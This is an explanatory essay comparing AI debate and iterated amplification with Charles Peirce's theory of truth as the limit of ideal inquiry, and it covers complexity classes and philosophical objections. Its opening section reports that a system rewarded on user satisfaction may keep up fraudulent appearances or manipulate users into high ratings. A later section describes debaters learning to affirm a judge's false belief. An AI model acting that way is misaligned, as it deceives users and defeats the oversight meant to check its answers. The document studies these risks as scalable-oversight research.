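# Truth as the limit of ideal inquiry, and what AI debate and amplification converge on

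## The question: can the right answer be defined by the procedure that reaches it?

Some questions have answers that nobody can look up, such as which of two designs for a public transit system would serve a city better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this example to show the limits of the ordinary ways of training an AI system. A system that learns to imitate human judgments will copy their faults, which may be large. If it learns instead from the long-term health of real transit networks, each new data point takes ten years to arrive.

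To train the system, the developer rates its answers, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. For the transit question, the developer could base the rating on readers' approval or on some quick measurement that usually goes along with quality. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system under strong pressure to raise such a number may do so in ways unrelated to quality. If the number is user satisfaction, they say, the system may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot efficiently check. It also arises when the facts are definite. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records, then answers yes or no for each law on whether the company broke it.

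A developer can also name a procedure and count whatever answer it ends with as right. Long before AI, the American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) held that a true opinion is the one on which inquiry would finally settle. Debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for training AI systems, have a similar structure. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published papers on both in 2018. The two methods are still proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

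### Standards outside and inside the procedure

A criminal trial is meant to establish whether the defendant committed the crime. That fact doesn't depend on the verdict, so a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. In the coin toss before a football match, however, the procedure defines the right answer. Under the rules, the team that wins the toss chooses ends. No other fact determines which team should choose, so a fair toss can't pick the wrong one.

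Debate and amplification resemble both a coin toss and a trial. During training they work like the toss, because the outcome of the procedure alone determines the reward. But the developer wants from them what people want from a trial, which is a result that matches the facts.

Both standards have problems. An outside standard gives the developer no basis for a reward when nobody can compare the answer with the facts. An inside standard always yields a reward, but it has trouble with an event that has left no surviving trace, because the event happened and no procedure will ever show that it did. Still, an inside standard may be the only one available for some questions. For example, how much extra waiting time people should accept for a cheaper railway depends partly on what they value. Christiano and colleagues say that they have no external measure of a good answer. In amplification, what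 counts as a good answer is implicit in how a person combines the answers to smaller questions, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

### Who does what

Ideal inquiry is investigation that goes on as long as further or better work could change its conclusion. Investigators gather evidence, test one another's hypotheses, find mistakes and start again, and no deadline, budget or death stops them. Nobody has ever carried out such an inquiry, and real science is at best an early part of one. It converges if its answers eventually stop changing, or if they get and stay arbitrarily close to a single answer, as successive measurements of a physical constant might.

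*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, a person or a weaker model standing in for one, reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximize its own chance of winning. After training, the developer can take the opening answer and skip the argument.

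Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer, and a judge might be satisfied at that point. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, Alice's only safe opening is the best one, because Bob can beat any other by naming a better one. The judge therefore doesn't have to survey every destination.

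All this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, Amodei and Irving concede that they cannot guarantee that debate will arrive at the best play or at correct statements, and that people might be poor judges.

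In amplification, a person answers a question that is too hard to answer alone by asking copies of a model smaller questions that would help. There is no opponent. The person sees each answer before asking the next question, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question. For the transit designs, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs less in total and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split again into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

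The next step is distillation, in which the developer trains the model to give directly the answers that the person gave with the model's help. The improved model becomes the helper in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Once the model has learned to copy the person's simple answers, the person can use those to reach slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. Christiano and colleagues describe this as training the model on a target that moves ahead of it. The scheme depends on the assumption that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly.

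The two methods are close relatives. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better.

### Equilibrium and fixed point

If training goes well, debate ends in an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Consider a two-by-two game in which Row picks Top or Bottom, Column picks Left or Right, and Column pays Row the number in the cell they selected.

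| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 |

Top and Left form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by moving alone. Row would get 0 instead of 1 by moving to Bottom, and Column would pay 2 instead of 1 by moving to Right. In every other cell, at least one player would do better by moving. At Bottom and Right, for instance, Column pays 3 and would pay less by moving to Left.

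In debate, a strategy is a whole way of arguing, and the payoff is the chance of winning. An equilibrium is honest if the debaters give and defend correct answers. Irving and colleagues hope that every equilibrium is honest if lying is the harder task. The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee this, because it refers only to the players' payoffs, which the judge decides.

Amplification is instead meant to reach a fixed point, a set of answers that a procedure returns unchanged when applied to them. For example, 2 is a fixed point of the rule "halve the number and add 1", because applying the rule to 2 gives 2. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 10, gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, with the distance from 2 halving at each step.

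In amplification, the model's complete set of answers takes the place of the number. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes the rule as Amp(M), the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to the model M. The developer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Given unlimited data, model size and training time, M reaches a fixed point of the rule, where a person consulting M gives the same answers as M alone. This limit is called HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealized tree of people consulting people.

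### Three classes of problem

Theorems about AI debate and amplification describe how hard a question a limited judge can settle with these methods. The measure of difficulty comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 100, an algorithm whose step count is the square of the length takes 10,000 steps. One whose step count is 2 to the power of the length takes about 10^30, too many for any computer to finish in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The proofs usually model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, which is reliable but can do only a modest amount of work.

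NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a list of 300 such users is a short proof that the group exists, because a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs.

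PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below 2^100 is one example. A program can test the numbers one at a time, storing little more than the current number and the running total, each about a hundred binary digits long. This takes very little memory, but the program would run for far too long to be practical. There is also no obvious short proof that the total is correct, so a judge who sees only the total has no practical way to check it. Determining which player wins a game of Go under perfect play is also in PSPACE if the number of turns is limited.

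P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge who checks a single proposed answer can solve problems in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge, watching a debate between perfect players, can solve any problem in PSPACE. They expect amplification to have similar power in theory, because PSPACE can be described equivalently by adversarial games of polynomial length or by recursion to polynomial depth.

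How much this gains depends on the classes being different, and nobody has proved even that P differs from NP. Fortnow believes it does but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He gave that figure after AI systems had refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proved another, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

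The scale may also measure the wrong thing. Irving and colleagues say their complexity arguments are only analogies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that any AI system will solve the worst cases of the problems in such arguments. They think an AI system's advantage over people will more likely come from facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. A proof that perfect players win with the right answer does not show how the players come to know that answer.

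### Three tests

A procedure can have a fixed point and still never settle there. The rule "subtract the number from 10" has a fixed point at 5, but starting from 3 it gives 7, then 3, then 7, forever. The same can happen in games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whoever loses wants to switch, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal chances, and players who keep switching to the best reply to the other's last move cycle without reaching it. A single debate may also fail to settle. If each new statement still swings the judge at the end, Irving and colleagues say, the method is not working, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points to check for this.

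Where a procedure ends can depend on where it starts. For example, squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged. Repeated squaring leads towards 0 if it starts from one half, but stays at 1 if it starts there. Similarly, a second community of inquirers, or a second training run, might finish with a different answer. Two-player zero-sum games offer some protection, because all their equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. But if the judge likes Alaska and Bali equally well, debaters can still settle on either answer.

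The end point can also vary with the judge. Lechner and colleagues define the correct answer, for a given judge, as the one a debater can defend against every possible reply. They consider only judges for whom each question has exactly one such answer, but that answer may differ from judge to judge.

A procedure can reach the same end point from every starting point and still be wrong. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads to 2 from any starting number, but as a method of finding out how many moons the Earth has, it gives the wrong answer, because the Earth has one. A judge with a fixed false belief can have the same effect on debate. If no statement will shift the belief, debaters who want to win learn to affirm it, neither gains by changing course, and every training run that settles will settle there. The answer is then correct by the inside standard, even though it is false.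 Lechner and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for whatever answers the judge's decision rule picks out, and they add that it is unclear whether a human judge can apply a rule that agrees with the real ground truth on every question.

Ideal inquiry looks safer than the halving rule because inquirers respond to evidence, and anyone who looked would count one moon. Peirce thought this responsiveness was enough to connect the final result of inquiry to the truth, and he spent about four decades working out how.

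## Peirce's account of truth, 1868 to 1911

Peirce set out his account in two essays for *Popular Science Monthly*. The first, published in November 1877, is about how people settle their opinions, and the second, published in January 1878, is about what words such as "real" mean. Drafts for both survive in *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*. William James, the psychologist and philosopher, heard Peirce read an introductory chapter of that book in November 1872 and thought it admirable.

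### Four ways to settle an opinion

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce treats a belief as a habit of acting in a certain way when the occasion arises. Doubt is an uneasy state that people try to escape, and Peirce calls this effort inquiry. The doubt has to be real, so writing down a question isn't enough to start an inquiry. Inquiry stops when the doubt ends, and Peirce concludes that its only object is to settle opinion. A firm belief satisfies its owner whether it is true or false, even though people may say they want a true opinion and not just a settled one.

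If so, any method of making beliefs firm should be good enough, and Peirce compares four. The simplest, which he calls the method of tenacity, is to cling to what one already thinks and avoid whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce objects that the method won't last, because the people who use it live among others who think differently, and sooner or later it occurs to them that other people's opinions may be as good as their own. He doesn't call the method irrational, because its users don't aim to be rational.

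Under the method of authority, the state decides what everyone should believe, teaches it to the young and silences anyone who disagrees. Peirce thinks this works much better than tenacity, and he notes that some organized faiths have lasted for very long periods. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will also notice that those in other countries and centuries have held very different doctrines. They see that they believe what they do because of where they happened to grow up, and begin to doubt their beliefs.

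The a priori method does not use force. People talk matters over, look at them in different lights and gradually settle on what seems "agreeable to reason". Peirce takes this phrase to mean whatever people are inclined to believe, as opposed to what agrees with experience. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Someone else might prefer Kepler's theory, which fits the spheres inside and around the regular solids. The method provides no way to choose between the two theories. Peirce says it makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, which follows fashion, and that metaphysicians have therefore swung between material and spiritual philosophies since the earliest times.

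Peirce thinks the a priori method fails for much the same reason as the method of authority, because accidental causes still shape the beliefs it produces. More discussion removes the effects of some accidents but magnifies those of others. He imagines that, with no government interfering, he consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is immoral. Then he learns that Hindus, whose culture he respects, have resisted Christianity chiefly because they think Christians treat women immorally. He sees that accidental causes shape such sentiments even when no government does.

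The argument so far concerns only the stability of beliefs, which doesn't guarantee their truth. If fashion stopped changing and everybody found the same doctrine agreeable, no disagreement would unsettle anyone, but the doctrine could still be false. Peirce therefore also requires that beliefs be caused by "something upon which our thinking has no effect" and that can affect everyone. The method of science assumes that such things exist, that they act on people's senses according to regular laws, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion.

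Peirce admits that a method resting on this assumption can't also prove it, but he gives four reasons for not doubting it. First, using the method never casts doubt on the assumption. Second, a person troubled by two conflicting statements already concedes, vaguely, that there is some one thing to which a statement should conform. Third, everybody uses the method about a great many things. Fourth, the method has had great success in settling opinion. A determined skeptic could resist all four, since they show mostly what people assume and how well the assumption has served them. Peirce isn't trying to convert such a skeptic; he says he has no doubt himself and leaves anyone with a living doubt to consider the matter.

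Of the four methods, only the fourth, science, can be followed wrongly by its own standard. The state, for example, can't misapply the method of authority if its own opinion is the only test. A scientist can reason badly from good observations, and finds this out by investigating further.

### What a person takes on by calling something true

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguishes three grades of clearness. People reach the first when they can use an idea without hesitation, and the second when they can define it in abstract terms. They reach the third when they consider what possible practical effects they take the idea's object to have. Peirce says that their conception of those effects is their whole conception of the object. Philosophers call this rule the pragmatic maxim. Under it, calling a thing hard means that many other substances will not scratch it.

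He then turns to reality. Every child uses the idea with confidence, which is the first grade of clearness. For the second, Peirce defines the real as whatever has its characters regardless of what anyone thinks they are. If a man dreamt of a dragon last night, it is real that he dreamt, because no opinion can change that, but the dragon isn't real, because it had only the features he dreamt it to have. For the third grade, Peirce asks what effects real things have. He answers that they cause beliefs, so he needs to say how true beliefs differ from false ones. He says that the truth means "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what that opinion represents. He explains in a footnote that "fated" means only that something is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

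The second and third grades seem to conflict, since the second makes the real independent of opinion and the third ties it to a final opinion. Peirce replies that the real is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, though perhaps not of thought in general. He allows that human perversity might cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but says this wouldn't make it true. If another species later arose with the ability and the will to investigate, it would arrive at the true opinion.

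Peirce did not object to defining a true statement as one that represents reality, as a dictionary might. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg 2014) places such definitions at the second grade of clarity. Nobody can work out what to expect from them, because nobody can examine the reality behind a belief separately and check that the two match. At the third grade, a person who holds a statement true expects that further inquiry will not overturn it.

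Peirce gave an example in 1900, which Liszka (2019) quotes at length in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*. A man agrees that a fire he has seen was about three miles away. In effect, he has said that if somebody took the standard yard from the Houses of Parliament and laid it end to end from where he stood to the fire, the count would come to about 5,280. If careful measurements kept giving 4,000, he would have to take back what he said.

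The philosopher Christopher Hookway builds his interpretation on commitments of this kind. Howat, in *Hookway's Peirce on Assertion & Truth*, explains that saying "it is true that the fire was three miles away" has the same force as saying "the fire was three miles away". Every assertion therefore carries the commitment, whether or not the speaker uses the word "true". In Hookway's version, if a statement is true, anyone who inquired into it long enough and well enough would reach a belief in it that further evidence would not disturb. Howat argues that this isn't meant to name a property that all and only true statements share. Such a definition would fail if inquiry could never reach even one truth, and lost facts seem to be examples of such truths.

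Peirce also wanted to keep the dictionary definition. In Aikin and Heney's symposium on Robert Lane's book (both are titled *Peirce on Realism and Idealism*), Lane quotes a 1910 manuscript in which Peirce denies that any grade of clearness makes another unnecessary. Peirce calls the grades kinds and refuses to call them stages. Lane concludes that, for Peirce, a true belief is one that represents reality, and that the practical consequence is that enough investigation would permanently establish it.

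### Why Peirce expected inquirers to agree

Peirce's first reason is that all inquirers face the same world. One scientist may work out the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another from the apparent shift in the positions of stars, and others from laboratory experiments or electrical measurements. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each scientist improves their method. Peirce attributes this convergence to a force outside the investigators. The example suits his point because an error in timing an eclipse is unlikely to match a laboratory error in both size and direction.

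Peirce argues in a manuscript that if investigation leads people to the same opinion whatever they believed at the start, it must include observation, and its conclusion must in the end depend entirely on what they observe. It follows, he says, that no argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. This dependence on observation separates science from the a priori method, whose followers also converse and criticize one another.

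The second reason is mathematical. As Liszka shows, Peirce held as early as 1868 that all reasoning that goes beyond its premises infers something about a whole from a sample. In another of his essays of 1878, Peirce imagines drawing beans one at a time from a bag, putting each back and mixing the beans before the next draw. Suppose that two-thirds of the beans in a sack are black and that nobody knows this. The standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically falls from the real one, is

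√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the real share and n the number of draws. With p at two-thirds, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points after 100 draws and about 2.4 after 400. At 400 draws, then, the observed share will fall between roughly 62 and 71 percent about nineteen times out of twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, but no positive margin is too small to reach.

Further sampling also corrects a misleading start, even if nobody notices that it was misleading. Suppose that only three of the first ten beans are black, so the sack seems to hold mostly white beans. If two-thirds of the next 390 are black, then 263 of the 400 are black, or just under 66 percent.

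The theorem behind this is the law of large numbers. In Jacob Bernoulli's version, from 1713, the chance that the observed share differs from the true share by more than any chosen margin shrinks towards zero as the draws increase. This leaves open whether the observed share might still stray outside the margin from time to time. In 1909 Émile Borel proved a stronger version, in which the observed share, with probability 1, eventually comes within the margin and stays there. Probability 1 is not absolute certainty, as Peirce pointed out in 1901. An endless run of white beans is possible, although its probability is zero.

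The law leads to the true share only if the draws are fair and the reports are accurate. If the person drawing mistakes one black bean in ten for a white one, the reported share will approach 60 percent, and more draws will only make that wrong figure more precise. Peirce would answer that inquiry covers the observer as well as the sack, so someone else can look at the beans, or look at them in better light. That helps only if some available check doesn't have the same fault.

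A theory is also harder to sample than a sack of beans, so the sack is at best an analogy for testing theories. Peirce thought that scientists test a theory by deriving as many predictions as they can, checking them and judging the combined weight of the results. But he conceded, in a remark that Legg quotes, that predictions "are not units", since some are more detailed than others. Without units, we can't estimate the share of predictions that come true, and the formula for the standard error doesn't apply.

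Peirce did not expect everybody to agree. In 1903 he wrote that science treats a question as settled when all competent persons agree. This is reasonable, but he added that a scientist will take a large enough departure from the general scientific view as a sign of incompetence. A community that excludes dissenters on that ground can reach agreement whatever the facts are. Competent people can also be slow to change their minds. Liszka notes that Peirce himself still believed in the inheritance of acquired traits after August Weismann's work of the 1880s had provided evidence against it. In a 1911 manuscript, Peirce described a readiness to change one's beliefs in the face of remarkable evidence as the mark of a sane man.

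A person can draw only so many beans in a lifetime, while the law of large numbers describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit. Peirce concluded in 1878 that to reason logically, people must identify their interests with those of a community that has no fixed limits. He saw no reason to think that the human race would last forever and no proof that it wouldn't, but he held that logic required only the hope that it might outlast any given date.

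### From "will" to "would", and from a law to a hope

Peirce then extended hope to his account of truth itself. In the original 1878 essay, he wrote that scientists are "fully persuaded" that investigation will settle every question to which they can apply it, and he called this a great law. When he revised the essay, he changed the conviction to "a cheerful hope" and the great law to a great hope. Liszka, following the editors of Peirce's *Collected Papers*, dates these changes to 1893. He also quotes most of the other passages that show how Peirce's position changed.

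| Year | Peirce on whether inquiry converges |
|---|---|
| 1871 | Given enough time, people will reach final agreement on every question. |
| 1878 | Investigation will settle every question to which scientists can apply it, if they push it far enough. |
| 1885 | Enough investigation would be sure to produce a final opinion, but people may never reach it. |
| 1893 | Inquirers may only hope to settle the particular questions they are working on. |
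| 1896 | They hope for one lasting result, without necessarily having much confidence in it. |
| 1900 | Measurements would approach a limit if the inquiry never stopped. |
| 1902 | Induction cannot end in a false conclusion if people conduct it rightly and persist long enough. |
| about 1906 | Questions do generally get settled once scientists investigate them. |

One of the two changes is from "will" to "would". A war or a loss of interest could falsify the prediction that people will agree, but the conditional claim that they would agree if they kept inquiring can be true even if they stop tomorrow.

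Peirce already used the word "would" in 1878, in the passage about a later species, but his view of conditionals at that time gave him little basis for it. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and asked whether it was hard. He answered that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question about how people choose to arrange their language, not a question of fact. By the same reasoning, there would be no fact about what inquirers would have concluded if they had gone on. In the symposium with Aikin and Heney, Howat says that the later change of wording reflects a change in Peirce's metaphysics, and that most commentators think the account probably fails without that change. According to Lane, by the 1900s Peirce counted possibilities and general laws among real things. If they are real, it can be a fact that the diamond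 would have resisted scratching, and also that an unfinished inquiry would have ended in a certain way.

The other change is that Peirce came to treat the success of inquiry as a hope rather than a prediction. A person looking for lost keys doesn't have to believe that they will turn up, but the search makes sense only if they might. In the same way, someone who investigates a question hopes that it has an answer and that investigation can find it. Peirce took from Kant the idea of a regulative principle, which is an assumption that guides an activity without describing how things are. Around 1890 he called such a principle an "intellectual hope". The hope applies to one question at a time, so it doesn't require that there be a time when every question has been answered, since new ones can keep arising.

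### A hope or a theorem?

Hookway and Cheryl Misak, another leading interpreter, think that this hope is Peirce's considered view. In Hookway's account, Peirce came to treat convergence as regulative soon after 1878. Misak argues for a similar position on more philosophical grounds. According to Howat, she has in mind an assumption that people have to make in order to inquire at all, even if they are in no position to assert it. Misak worries that if convergence made statements true, a failed inquiry could turn a truth into a falsehood.

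Liszka argues that Peirce went on claiming more than this. In Liszka's view, the hope is supported by the law of large numbers, which shows that inquiry would converge, and by the record of inquiry so far. Replying to the philosopher Josiah Royce in 1885, Peirce argued that people already have the final opinion on a vast number of questions. Even if one in a hundred of the beliefs that nobody now doubts is wrong, dictionaries, directories and guidebooks are still full of settled facts. Liszka's best evidence is Peirce's 1902 application for Carnegie funding, in which Peirce promised to show that even a malign power ruling the universe could not make induction go wrong in the end, provided that people conducted it rightly and kept at it. Peirce wrote this nine years after revising the essay, so he cannot simply have retreated from confidence to hope.

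Still, the theorem gives less support than Liszka wants from it. Suppose somebody keeps changing the contents of the sack, so that the draws come out as one black bean, two white, four black, eight white and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The observed share of black beans never settles, because it is one-third at the end of every white run and more than two-thirds at the end of every black one. Peirce's claim of 1902 survives only in the sense that sampling which reaches no conclusion doesn't reach a false one. He had made a similar point in the passage about the fire, where he wrote that after a billion measurements the results might begin to cluster less and less, and that we hope there is a value which they would approach without limit. The theorem shows what happens if there is a fixed share and the draws are fair. As Misak and Hookway say, we can only hope that a given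 question is like this.

The theorem also can't settle whether truth consists in convergence, a view Liszka believes Peirce never gave up. The law of large numbers assumes a sack that already holds a definite share of black beans, and shows that sampling would find that share. This gives us reason to think that inquiry would reach the truth about the sack, but not that the share is two-thirds because inquirers would agree that it is. Liszka accepts that inquiry cannot resolve some matters, and for those neither the law nor the record of past success offers any support.

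## Objections to truth as ideal agreement, and the repairs, 1908 to 2024

Peirce held that a statement is true if and only if enough good inquiry would lead people to a lasting belief in it. Either direction of this claim could fail without the other, since a fact might escape every inquiry, or inquirers might settle permanently on a mistake.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Bertrand Russell pressed the worry about lasting mistakes, although at first his targets were other pragmatists, William James and F. C. S. Schiller, who had explained truth as what it is useful to believe. In an article of January 1908, reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*, Russell replied that they were confusing a criterion of truth with its meaning. A reader can find out whether a library has a book by looking in the catalogue. But even if the catalogue had no mistakes, "the library has the book" would mean that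 the book is on the shelves, not that the catalogue lists it. Usefulness could likewise be a perfect sign of truth without being what people mean by "true".

The same argument works against anyone who thinks truth consists in agreement. It has less force if Peirce was only describing what people commit themselves to when they call something true, as Hookway and Misak believe. Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges* (2024), thinks Peirce held the stronger view that truth consists in agreement. In a 1901 dictionary entry, Peirce wrote that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" consists in the fact that the further we pushed our studies, the more strongly that conclusion would force itself on us.

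In another essay in the same book, Russell argued that Schiller's theory would allow persecution to make a doctrine true, because persecution can make the doctrine useful to believe. If success were the only standard, he wrote, "ironclads and Maxim guns" would have to settle questions of metaphysics. Peirce has a good reply. He had rejected the method of authority, and he counted only agreement that comes from evidence about things our thinking doesn't affect. Beliefs held out of fear would not last once the persecutors had gone and inquiry had started again.

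In 1905 Peirce still held that human perversity could postpone the final opinion but not change it. Hookway, in *Truth and Reality*, finds this too confident. Scientists who measure the speed of light use what they already believe to improve their methods. If those beliefs are wrong, nothing guarantees that careful work will ever lead them to the truth. Peirce could answer that such inquiry isn't good enough to count. But then he has to say what good inquiry is, and his account would be circular if he defined it as whatever leads to the truth.

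Russell turned to Peirce himself in 1939. Legg reports that Russell asked whether the claim that inquirers will agree is a generalization from the history of research, a faith in human perfectibility, a prophecy, or a guess about what would happen if scientists kept getting cleverer. He thought the claim was very rash on any of these readings. He added that the last man on earth will probably be too busy keeping warm and finding food for his opinions to be any wiser than ours. Legg replies that the "end" of inquiry is its aim, not its last moment, and compares it to the frictionless plane in physics, which nobody has ever built. This answers the objection about the last man. The charge of rashness has more force against Peirce's position in 1878, when he predicted agreement, than against his later position, when he only hoped for it.

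### Can theories approach a limit?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected that the idea of approaching a limit depends on "nearer than", which mathematicians have defined for numbers but not for theories. For example, 299,800 is nearer than 300,000 to the speed of light in kilometres per second, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far Newton's theory of gravity is from the truth.

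Robert Almeder suggested that the probability that a statement is correct approaches a limit of 1. Legg objects that taking more measurements only makes scientists' estimate more likely to fall within a chosen margin of the real value, as with the beans in Peirce's sack. It doesn't make them ever more certain of one exact figure. Misak concedes Quine's point and says that Peirce needs only eventual consensus, since inquiry can go badly wrong for generations on the way. But Peirce did write that the error in scientific statements should shrink, as the error in 3.14159 does when someone calculates more decimal places of π.

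Legg replies that scientists can compare theories without measuring their distance from the truth. If two theories are the same except that one contains an extra hypothesis, which correctly predicts something the other does not, the theory with the extra hypothesis is nearer to the truth. Legg allows that a better theory may also make false predictions. Legg's example is Copernicus's theory, which implied that Venus should appear to change noticeably in size during the year. Observers saw no such change, but a growing number of astronomers accepted the theory because its successes were so striking. But the prediction was correct, as telescopes later showed that the apparent width of Venus varies about sixfold. Inquirers can therefore be wrong about which predictions have failed, as well as about which theory is better.

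This kind of comparison makes sense of progress, but progress toward the truth doesn't have to converge on it. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on get nearer to 2 at every step but never come within 1 of it. Theories could likewise keep improving forever and remain a long way from the truth.

Quine also saw no reason to think that all the evidence people could ever gather would favour one theory over every possible rival. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special theory of relativity are a small example from physics. Lorentz explained the behaviour of moving clocks and rods by their motion through an ether, a medium at absolute rest. Einstein's theory has no ether, but it predicts the same result for every measurement. Peirce could say that the two theories have the same content, since by the pragmatic maxim a difference that could never show up in experience is no difference.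 That may be right about the ether, but it is harder to accept if the rivals are complete accounts of the world that seem to contradict each other throughout.

Legg answers Quine by treating the single answer as a hope, and suggests that people who expect to agree are more likely to discover whatever truth there is. This is a reason to work as if each question had one answer, but it isn't evidence that each one does. Peirce said much the same in a 1908 letter to the philosopher Victoria Welby. He defined truth as the belief to which enough inquiry would lead, but did not claim that there must be such a belief. If two rival beliefs passed every test for ever, neither would be true by this definition.

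Other critics have argued that the idea of an ideal end of inquiry is incoherent. Richard Rorty argued that there can't be an audience so good that convincing it would guarantee truth, just as there can't be a largest whole number, since one can always add 1. Legg replies that a process without a last step can still have a definite result. For example, the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... is exactly 1, although it has no final term.

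Mark Johnston's version relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms, some truths of arithmetic do not follow from it. Johnston concludes that truth can't be whatever follows from the ideal theory. Legg answers that Peirce doesn't need one ideal theory. Peirce can hope that every question will eventually be answered without supposing that there will be a time when all of them have been answered, just as everybody has a father although nobody is the father of everybody. This meets Johnston's argument, because Gödel's theorem applies to a fixed set of axioms and inquirers can go on adding new ones, but Legg's answer doesn't guarantee that they would add the right ones.

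### Lost facts

King Harold of England must have sneezed some definite number of times, perhaps none, on 14 October 1066, the day he died at the Battle of Hastings. Presumably nobody counted, and any trace of the sneezes disappeared long ago. Suppose he sneezed four times. Then "Harold sneezed four times that day" is true, so by Peirce's account enough good inquiry would lead people to believe it. But no inquiry would do so. Either the statement isn't true, or a statement can be true even if no inquiry would lead people to believe it.

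Peirce raised the problem of lost facts himself in 1878, and answered that nobody can be sure what people will not know in a few hundred years. He liked to tell the story of Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could never discover. Within about 25 years, chemists were determining it from starlight with the spectroscope. J. J. C. Smart replied that science already tells us enough to rule out ever discovering some facts, such as how many times Winston Churchill sneezed on a certain date in 1941. Klemick makes a stronger objection, that defending Peirce's account requires a reason to believe that every lost fact would turn up, not just that any particular one might.

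A bolder response is to deny that there is any truth about Harold's sneezes. Peirce sometimes took this view. He wrote in 1885 that "an unknowable reality is nonsense", and in 1905 that if opinion on a question would swing back and forth for ever, the question has no true answer. Hookway suggests a milder version, in which Caesar really did sneeze a definite number of times one morning but no statement of the number counts as true. Further evidence could not show that somebody who says "three" or somebody who says "four" is wrong, so on Peirce's approach the word "true" has little use here.

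Both versions make truth depend on the survival of evidence. Suppose a monk recorded the number of Harold's sneezes and the only copy burned in 1200. If truth is what inquirers starting today would find, the fire destroyed a truth about 1066 without changing anything that happened then. This also creates a logical problem, because Harold certainly sneezed either an even or an odd number of times, but it would be neither true that the number was even nor true that it was odd.

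One could instead give the ideal inquirers better access. Somebody who stood next to Harold all day would have known the answer, and perhaps that is the inquirer who matters. But an extra companion might have brought a cold or some pepper, which would have changed the number. The account must also specify which vantage points are good enough. If they are those from which people would see what really happened, then the account uses truth to explain ideal inquiry, when it was supposed to use ideal inquiry to explain truth.

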